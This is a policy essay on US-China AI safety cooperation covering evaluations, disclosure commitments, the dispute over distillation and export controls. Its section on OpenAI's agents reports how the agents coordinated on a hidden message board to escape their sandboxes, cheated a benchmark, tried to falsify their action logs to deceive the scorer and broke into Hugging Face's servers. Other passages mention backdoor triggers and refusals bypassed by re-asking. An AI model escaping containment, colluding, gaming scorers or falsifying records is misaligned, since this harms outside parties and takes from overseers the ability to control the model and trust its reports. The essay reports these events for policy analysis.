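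Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has tracked models from American, Chinese and European developers since late 2025. It scores each model on its dangerous abilities and on how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores into a risk index.

Americans could raise some of the same objections to these studies that Chinese readers raise to CAISI's. Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed. The lab's coloured zones are broad, so two models in the same zone may differ a lot. Concordia's combined index can give a capable model with good safeguards the same score as a weak model with none, though the two would need very different precautions. Concordia relies largely on public tests, which outsiders can repeat but developers may have used in training. CAISI's secret tests are harder to train on, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

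### What a tester can't see from outside

Outsiders who download a model learn nothing about a stronger one that only the developer's staff use, or about secret military systems. They also can't tell from the weights how the company worked. For example, Reuters reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. Outsiders can measure how the final model behaves, but not what Z.ai tested during the delay or whether it fixed anything. This is a serious gap when judging whether a rival is careful, because a careless company can produce one safe model by luck.

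Tests of a downloaded model also don't show how well a company protects its online service. DeepSeek and Z.ai can add filters to their services, watch for suspicious users and ban them. Someone who runs the model on private computers can avoid all of that and can usually also remove the refusals trained into it. The British institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks with much less effort, by asking again a few times.

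Testers could miss some dangers even in the model they have. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For instance, a model with a hidden instruction to write faulty code whenever it sees a rare phrase would pass thousands of tests that didn't contain the phrase. The warning is technically reasonable and applies equally to American models, but no Chinese developer can disprove it by doing well on tests. Tests can also miss more ordinary problems. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 kept copying code from memory after the testers had told it not to, yet it would have received full marks on a test that checked only its answers.

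### Help or propaganda

Published criticism can help a rival's developers. If Z.ai learns from CAISI that its model answers too many sensitive biological questions, the company can fix this in the next version, though not in the copies that people have already downloaded.

A reader in Beijing can learn nothing from CAISI's criticism of Chinese models if CAISI would have called them inferior whatever it found. Its favourable findings on price and mathematics are good evidence that it would not have done so, but Lutnick's comments were the most prominent part of the 2025 announcement.

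Commercial competition makes matters worse. The House committee's report calls for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and opens by comparing those models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually paid carriers to remove. A Chinese company that reads this will probably suspect that the next safety test is meant to justify a ban. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats.

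In *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng introduced an American think-tank report on the dangers of Chinese AI. It told readers that the report did not represent objective fact and that the security threats it described served to lobby for suppressing China. The magazine still printed a translation, including the claim that DeepSeek's R1 had beaten the average human score on a virology test, so people may read a rival's evidence closely even when they reject the rival's motives.

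CAISI could easily adopt some of OpenAI and Anthropic's practices. It could send a Chinese developer its results before publication, print the reply and leave the commerce secretary out of the technical announcement. None of this would require an agreement with Beijing. The developer might not answer, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. But even a short reply pointing out a wrong setting would be useful, and readers in both countries could judge the argument for themselves.

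A tester from a third country might be more convincing still. Japan's institute is independent of CAISI, but Chinese readers may not trust it much more, because Japan is an American ally. Singapore has better relations with both governments and has already helped lead an exercise that included Mandarin. But without the companies' consent, even Singapore could fully test only the models that anyone can download.

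## Commitments to publish safety research

Outside testers can measure how a released model behaves, but they need the developer to tell them how it trained the model, what went wrong during training and which models its staff use internally. In September 2026, shortly before the American and Chinese governments held their AI talks, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party proposed that both countries commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control. Neither government has made that commitment. Some companies, including OpenAI, already publish a good deal. In August, OpenAI described how its agents had attacked another company.

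### What the think tank proposed

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also proposed an emergency line for urgent AI dangers, a definition of the "genuine security threats" that would justify slowing AI development, a working group on how to slow it, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments have since promised an incident channel and started a dialogue, which covers part of this list.

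The think tank argues that better alignment does not give a country or a company a lasting advantage, while secrecy makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. It thinks publication could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate. Chinese developers who used American methods would be less likely to lose control of their models. They also release most of their models openly, so users elsewhere would get safer models too. The proposal covers only alignment and control, and the think tank wants American companies to keep protecting their other technology.

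The claim about lasting advantage is too strong. Some alignment methods also make models much more capable, and a company whose agents reliably stay within their permissions can sell more of them. But publishing unilaterally can be justified without that claim, as long as the reduction in danger outweighs the commercial loss.

The proposal is less clear about who would do the publishing. Companies own most of this research, so two presidents can't simply promise to release it. The US government could publish what its agencies find, as CAISI often does, and make publication a condition of research grants. It would need the companies' consent or a law to publish their work.

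Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, gives another reason for openness. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that a big way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing" and what Americans are doing about it. She considers the attack by OpenAI's agents the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The think tank therefore wanted the American delegation to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese ask questions. Neither government seems to have said whether this happened.

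### What developers publish now

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks and usually release a report on each major model with its safety test results. Some also describe how people misuse their products. In September, Anthropic (2026) described hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists had used its model Claude. The company hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. A Chinese developer can use such a report without any agreement between governments, but may see a case involving Chinese hackers mainly as an accusation.

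Chinese developers tend to be more open about their models than about their safety work. They release the parameters and often explain their training methods in detail, but many say much less about dangerous abilities. DeepSeek did include a safety evaluation when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model in 2025. That July, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the worst risks, similar in outline to the American ones, though neither is a company with a leading commercial model. A government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also published a long study of the subject in 2025. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates *anquan* in the study's title as both "safety" and "security".

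At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had published frameworks by the deadline, while xAI had only a draft. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, the only Chinese company among the original signatories, had not published a framework by then.

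The same companies were less consistent in reporting on the safety of individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Neither company necessarily broke the Seoul pledge, which lets signatories withhold information that would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit. Each company decides when that exception applies.

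In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and be more open about their safety measures. The pledge set no date for publishing a framework, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a signatory has broken it. Zhipu's failure was visible because its Seoul commitment specified a document and a deadline. Any new commitment should do the same.

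### What the law requires

American disclosure duties come mainly from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But they may remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the state keeps the incident reports confidential, apart from an anonymized annual summary. The law's definition of a serious incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers, so it is debatable whether a break-in that hurts nobody counts.

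A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. The federal government has a "voluntary framework" for checking new models, but it has kept the terms secret, and plaintiffs are suing to make it release them. Chinese officials can point to this secrecy when Americans ask them to be more open.

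In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public generally has to give the internet regulator a safety assessment before launch. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their test results, which largely concern forbidden content. Since November 2025, most operators of computer networks have also had to report serious security incidents to the authorities within four hours. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about Chinese models that foreigners do not. A commitment to publish would be a bigger change for the Chinese government than for American companies that already publish under California law.

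### What OpenAI revealed about its agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, much of which is embarrassing to the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the report.

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several models for internal research. It ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, another tricked the service into sending requests to the internet on its behalf. Agents then used the service to exchange messages about how to get out of the sandboxes.

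An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, the managers who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its tests of the models' hacking skill. By 8 July the agents had built a new one.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had carelessly exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in the platform's software to take over many of its servers. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports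 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Most of the agents had already found a passing answer by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to find out how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect the cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

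Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security staff received an alert only on 19 July, when agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and they connected the alert to the Hugging Face break-in a day later. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

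### How much the disclosure proves

OpenAI's admission of 21 July is weak evidence of candour, because the victim had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not have hidden its role for long. The August report is better evidence, because outsiders could not have known that staff had seen warning signs in May. Journalists immediately reported this, in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which also reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. By September, state attorneys general were investigating the company and some members of Congress wanted hearings. By the logic of costly signals, a careless developer would have been less likely to publish the same facts.

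OpenAI still controlled what outsiders could check. It invited METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, and the safety researchers at Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning and declared that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could confirm how the attack unfolded but not OpenAI's account of the previous two months, when it missed its chances to prevent the attack.

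As Forlini points out, the technical report also leaves out the instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. It contains no code either, though Hugging Face had published a shorter account in July with lines of code and evidence from its systems. Some of OpenAI's caution may have been sensible, since details of an unrepaired flaw can help the next attacker. But that risk can't explain why OpenAI left out the instructions, which would help readers judge whether other developers' agents might do the same.

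According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller investigation should cover the models and safeguards involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies will work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI took five weeks to publish its report, and had to spend most of that time reconstructing what hundreds of agents had done.

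The investigators had an unusual difficulty because the agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. If the US government gives Beijing such records to prove that an attack was an accident, it may first have to prove that the agents didn't falsify them.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants a law that makes companies disclose any cyberattack by their agents and the steps that led to it, The Next Web reports. Toner points out that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a duty to publish a report at release would not have covered it. In CSET's summary, *Helen Toner* (2026), she argues that oversight has to reach the powerful systems that companies use internally. A US-China commitment would need to cover those systems too.

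### How Chinese readers used it

OpenAI and METR both published their findings in Chinese as well as English. Three days later, the newspaper of China's science ministry published a detailed account that drew heavily on them. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, found the account's tone neutral and technical. The newspaper repeated OpenAI's warning that capable agents can now get around technical controls, and asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time.

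Other Chinese media used the incident to praise Chinese AI. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one for help. An American official who wanted to block the next such report could cite those hashtags.

Some Chinese specialists drew more useful lessons. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat and restricting its privileges. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence, since ten thousand failures matter little if the next attempt works. He wanted developers to set firm limits on running time, computing power and network access. He also asked for stricter disclosure of AI incidents that separates confirmed facts from speculation, which is very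 close to what METR wants.

This supports Toner's view that evidence can spread between rivals, at least among specialists. It hasn't yet changed Chinese policy much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China will act seriously on AI safety only once it sees the problem as a domestic priority, as happened with climate change. ChinaTalk found little urgency in Beijing in late August.

The incident also showed how one-sided openness can help a rival. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released openly in June, and ran it on its own computers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Headlines about a Chinese model saving an American company were exaggerated. Hugging Face's head of machine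 learning said that GLM-5.2 had helped contain the attack quickly, but the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack. Z.ai got excellent publicity but no American research in return.

### What Beijing wants American companies to disclose

On 30 August, four days after OpenAI's report, the commentary account of China's state broadcaster published a long attack on Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the post's main condition for substantive talks was that the United States first prove its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. In the post, the broadcaster asked whether Washington should investigate its companies, make them explain their "identification mechanisms" and submit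 them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks.

That phrase probably refers to a dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) recalled that China's industry ministry had accused the tool of sending users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from its services, so it has a reason to find out who its users are. Yuyuan Tantian was therefore asking for disclosure about surveillance and unequal treatment of customers, while the think tank's proposal concerns research on keeping AI under control. Two governments could easily agree on "more disclosure" when one means the first kind and the other means the second.

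Neither the State Department nor Anthropic immediately replied to Bloomberg, and no American official seems to have answered the demand directly since. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". The Americans instead suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported.

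The Center for American Progress answered on Washington's behalf that the United States already does most of what the post demanded. It cited the Illinois audit law, the investigations of OpenAI and the government's temporary restrictions on two Anthropic models, and noted that Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the secret federal framework. This reply gives Washington too much credit, because none of these measures would make Anthropic explain how it identifies users, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

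American companies may be more ready for audits than their government. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing and outside audits of the most powerful models, modeled on aviation safety. An American audit law would therefore not have to look like a concession to Beijing. But in an essay on the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic supported talking to China about safety as far as possible, and thought these talks were most likely to succeed if America kept its lead in computing power. Chinese officials are unlikely to find that an attractive basis for cooperation.

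Beijing didn't insist on its conditions. The Chinese commerce ministry said on 9 September that it was willing to hold talks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). The first session went ahead that month without any new American audits. The post also offered no disclosure by Chinese companies in return. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan had proposed a fairer arrangement, in which the two sides would exchange safety-incident reports and evaluation methods on equal terms, according to AI Safety in China. OpenAI's report could serve as the first American contribution, and Beijing could ask a Chinese developer for a comparable one.

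### When publishing pays

Whether the United States should publish a safety method that China may never repay depends on the method. Suppose that publishing would reduce the chance of a serious Chinese AI accident by half a percentage point a year, say from 2% to 1.5%, and that the accident would cost the United States $1 trillion. All the numbers here are invented. The yearly benefit to the United States is:

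B = 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

G is the value of the Chinese research the United States would receive in return, here $6 billion, and C is the cost of publishing, mainly the help it gives Chinese competitors. The United States gains B − C if it publishes alone and B + G − C if both countries publish.

| Cost of publishing (C) | Gain if only the US publishes | Gain if both publish | Best policy |
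|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Publish regardless |
| $8 billion | −$3 billion | $3 billion | Publish only as part of a bargain that China keeps |
| $15 billion | −$10 billion | −$4 billion | Keep it secret |

The think tank's argument for one-sided publication is correct for the kind of method in the first row. Whatever China does, the United States gains $2 billion by publishing, so it has no reason to wait for a treaty or to stop if China cheats. Holding such a method back as a bargaining chip would cost the United States $2 billion a year until China agreed.

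A formal commitment matters in the second row, but it is tempting to break. If China publishes and the United States doesn't, the United States receives research worth $6 billion and pays nothing, which is better than the $3 billion it gets by publishing too. China faces the same temptation if its numbers are similar.

Suppose each country permanently stops publishing once it notices that the other has stopped. If this takes one year, the country that cheats gains an extra $3 billion in that year and loses $3 billion in every later year. Complying is then worthwhile if the agreement has at least a 50% chance each year of surviving into the next. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, that chance must be at least 71%. The two governments have often suspended talks, so the agreement looks fragile if violations take years to discover.

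The result depends heavily on the assumed half-point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. If publication reduced the risk by only 0.2 points, B would fall to $2 billion, and publishing alone would lose money even in the cheapest case. The half-point reduction also depends on Chinese developers reading and using the research. If there were only an even chance of that, then to average half a point, the method would have to reduce the risk by a full point when they did use it. Translating a report into Chinese is a cheap way to improve the odds.

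A company would weigh publication differently because it pays most of the cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. If it expected to suffer 1% of the damage from the accident, it would put B at $50 million instead of $5 billion, so it would keep the $3 billion method secret even though the country would gain from publication. The government would have to require publication or compensate the company.

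Incident reports are the best candidates for a legal duty to publish. OpenAI's report hurt its reputation and attracted investigators, but it probably harmed the country much less than it harmed the company. Chinese competitors learned little from it about building a better model, and everyone who runs agents learned what to watch for. Publishing research that makes agents reliable enough to sell would probably harm the country more than the company, because a rival's whole industry could profit from it.

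### What a company could leave out

A company could easily meet a commitment to publish and still mislead its readers. If it runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven that went well, it has not lied, but readers will think the model is safer than it is. A government could do the same with its own institutes' work. Readers in the other country would find this very hard to notice, so the cheating could continue for years.

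Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance, so that others can see which trials never produced a paper. AI developers could adopt this partial remedy for selective publication by registering their planned safety tests. A company that wants to keep its plans confidential could publish only a digital fingerprint of the list and reveal the list a year later. Anyone could then compare it with the published results. A determined company could still cheat by running a test unofficially first and registering it only if the result was good, but this would take extra work and some employees would know about it.

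Companies could also evade the commitment by delaying publication. A safety method published two years late is of little use when new models come out every few months, so the commitment needs deadlines. For incidents, METR's idea of a short first inquiry suggests two deadlines. A company could be required to report the basic facts within a couple of weeks and explain the causes within a few months.

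Someone also has to see the unpublished material to know whether a company is withholding too much. An auditor in the company's own country could do this without exposing secrets to the rival, and the Illinois law may create a profession of such auditors. Readers in each country would still have to trust the other country's auditors. Auditors could at least say what they were allowed to see, as METR did when it gave the dates and the number of transcripts, so that readers know which parts of the company's account nobody independent has checked.

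### Who decides what counts as safety

The think tank would publish research on "alignment and model control" and protect the rest, but many projects belong to both groups. OpenAI is spending more computing power on programs that read its agents' reasoning and look for misbehaviour. The same programs could help engineers build better agents by showing why an agent fails at its work. If companies decide which research counts as safety, they will tend to classify the valuable part as product development. Officials may also withhold too much, because they fear being blamed if a release helps a rival.

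*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the problem because a Chinese developer could in good faith meet the commitment with papers on filtering politically sensitive content. The two sides already disagree about the words. The think tank based its definition of dangers on a line in the August post that calls for separating a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. ChinaTalk translates the same line as "genuine safety threat", because the post then criticizes American companies' ability to label their competitors unsafe. The post calls for a scientific definition that both sides can accept. That request is reasonable, but experiments can't settle whether a cheap and capable open-weight model is a danger or just an inconvenient competitor.

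A short list of things to publish would be easier to agree on than a definition of safety. The list could include incident reports, the methods and full results of tests for whether agents exceed their permissions, and the rules for guarding model parameters. American and Chinese experts could revise it every year, starting from the topics that the 2025 Singapore document describes as safe for competitors to share. Some methods of overseeing AI systems lose value once they are public, so the list would have to leave those out. A short list would omit a lot of useful research, but readers in both countries would notice if a company failed to publish a listed item.

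## The dispute over copied models and its effect on sharing

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI models by asking them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. China's government rejects the charge. The dispute affects safety research because thorough testing also requires asking a model many questions, so a developer that fears copying may turn testers away too.

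### How distillation works

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained distillation as a way to improve a weaker "student" model with the answers of a stronger "teacher". Google researchers developed the original form in 2015, and companies still use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company that wants to distil a competitor's model goes through roughly these steps.

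1. It writes a large number of questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing software, or has a program write them.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher through the interface that paying customers use, and stores the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers. With software this is easy, because a computer can run each repair and keep the ones that work.
4. It trains the student to write the remaining answers itself.

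In the last step, the student sees a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = − average of ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, the loss for that token is 2.3, and at 60% it is 0.5. After many adjustments to reduce this loss, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for questions that nobody asked the teacher.

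Distillation doesn't give the copier access to the teacher model's parameters. Toner points out that it can't be used to steal a whole model, though it can shorten or replace parts of the training. The copier also chooses which of the teacher's outputs to copy. A company that wants a model that programs well will probably discard the teacher's refusals along with its mistakes. The student may then learn to program without learning to refuse requests, and its developer has to add safeguards separately.

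Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are especially valuable because they teach a method. American developers often hide their models' reasoning. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), US agencies say Chinese companies got around this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

### Why a tester can look like a copier

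A safety tester also sends a long series of similar questions, wants to read the model's reasoning, and tries to get past its safeguards. Some testers prefer that the developer not recognise them, so that they get the same model as everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some of this access in 2025, but a stranger who behaved the same way would look suspicious.

The American agencies regard thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as far beyond legitimate use, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a tester may need thousands of runs to detect a modest drop in how often an agent breaks rules, and each run can take dozens of queries.

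Testers and copiers differ in what they do with a model's answers. A tester needs a score and perhaps some examples, while a copier needs the full text. The developer can't see what happens to the answers after they leave its servers, and someone could steal them from an honest tester.

The danger also depends on what the records contain. Ten thousand refusals to help a poisoner would hardly improve a rival's programming model, but as many records of an agent working through a company's files would be much more useful because they show skilled work step by step. Tests of whether agents stay within their permissions produce such records, which is a good reason to keep those from closed models with the developer.

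### The charges of 2026

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to distil their models. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, repeated the charge in an April memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned copying can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The State Department also sent a cable abroad naming the three companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

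On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory against six companies. SecureWorld and The Next Web summarise the allegations.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Training of Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, and of Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's |
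| Alibaba | Use of Claude and GPT-5 answers to improve its Qwen models' customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning data, and a switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
| StepFun | Extraction of coding and agent skills through pools of employee accounts |
| Z.ai | Extraction of billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

The agencies described how the companies allegedly hid, for example by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and groups of accounts with similar payment details. Other developers can look for the same patterns. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed them.

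One of the charges against DeepSeek is weaker than it looks. The agencies called its figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before most of the American models it allegedly targeted, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so answers from those later models could have gone only into later versions of V3. For the original V3, the charge can apply only to data distilled from older models, such as variants of GPT-4. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offered no independent estimate of the cost.

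China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson also said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. The ministry defended distillation more than it denied that the six companies had done it. None of the six responded to requests for comment.

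The charge of double standards is only partly fair. Chinese developers release most of their models for others to build on, while American companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive. Still, Toner describes breaking those terms as a contractual violation, which is much less serious than stealing warhead designs.

### How much copying explains

Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. She thought it had given them some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. She said Chinese engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rests solely on theft. Just Security, an American national security journal, published a harsher but compatible assessment that China's gains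 in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

The reported amounts don't settle the question. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion a developer might use for a large model's basic training. But developers use much less data in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason or act as an agent, and 16 billion well-chosen tokens could make a big difference there. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese companies could do.

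Bessent went much further than Toner on the day of the advisory. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he told an audience in Dallas, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That would follow only if Chinese companies did nothing except imitate. After a student model has learned from a teacher model, a developer can train it further on problems with checkable answers, and it may well overtake the teacher on those problems.

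### Limits on American models and chips

The American government had already restricted access to two models for a different reason. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

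On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later, it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The order was a bad sign for joint testing. It required British government testers to get a licence, just as it did Chinese companies, so a similar order could stop an international test overnight. The interruption apparently didn't keep Fable 5's answers from Moonshot, if the agencies are right that the company used them for Kimi K3, which came out in July.

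On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to AI chips. The United States already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on such chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

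The rule could hurt Chinese developers badly. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). A joint safety test would probably need far fewer than 750 chips, so the direct effect on research should be small.

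The political effect is probably larger. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI talks with China, so his Chinese counterparts have to discuss shared dangers with an official whose department has just cut off part of their country's computing power.

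### What China did in return

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, it extended the suspension of its own export controls on gallium and other minerals until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). On 30 November the ministry announced that exporters of certain robots, their joints and their software would need licences from 29 December. It cited national security, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). The timing suggests a reply to the chip rule, but the ministry doesn't seem to have called it one. In August, by contrast, it openly tightened drone exports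 in response to a range of American restrictions.

A Chinese proposal from October, a month before the chip rule, matters more for joint research. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists 23 AI technologies whose export the ministry wants to ban or license. Several are security tools. China would ban the export of certain systems that verify whether media is authentic, and require an export licence for some highly accurate detectors of faked media and some AI methods for finding software flaws.

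The proposal could obstruct the joint work on open-source software that former American officials favoured in Kimmel's poll. A Chinese team could not share the flaws it found, and might also need a licence to share its method. Exporters must already register such exports while the ministry finishes the list, and the law firm Akin says it is still unclear which activities count.

### Containment or a route to technology

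Chinese officials have understandable reasons to see American safety proposals as containment. The agencies published their advisory shortly before the September talks, and the chip rule came three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration also considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but held back after American technology companies objected. If an American proposes safety tests before release, a Chinese official may reasonably ask whether a failed test would be used to justify a ban.

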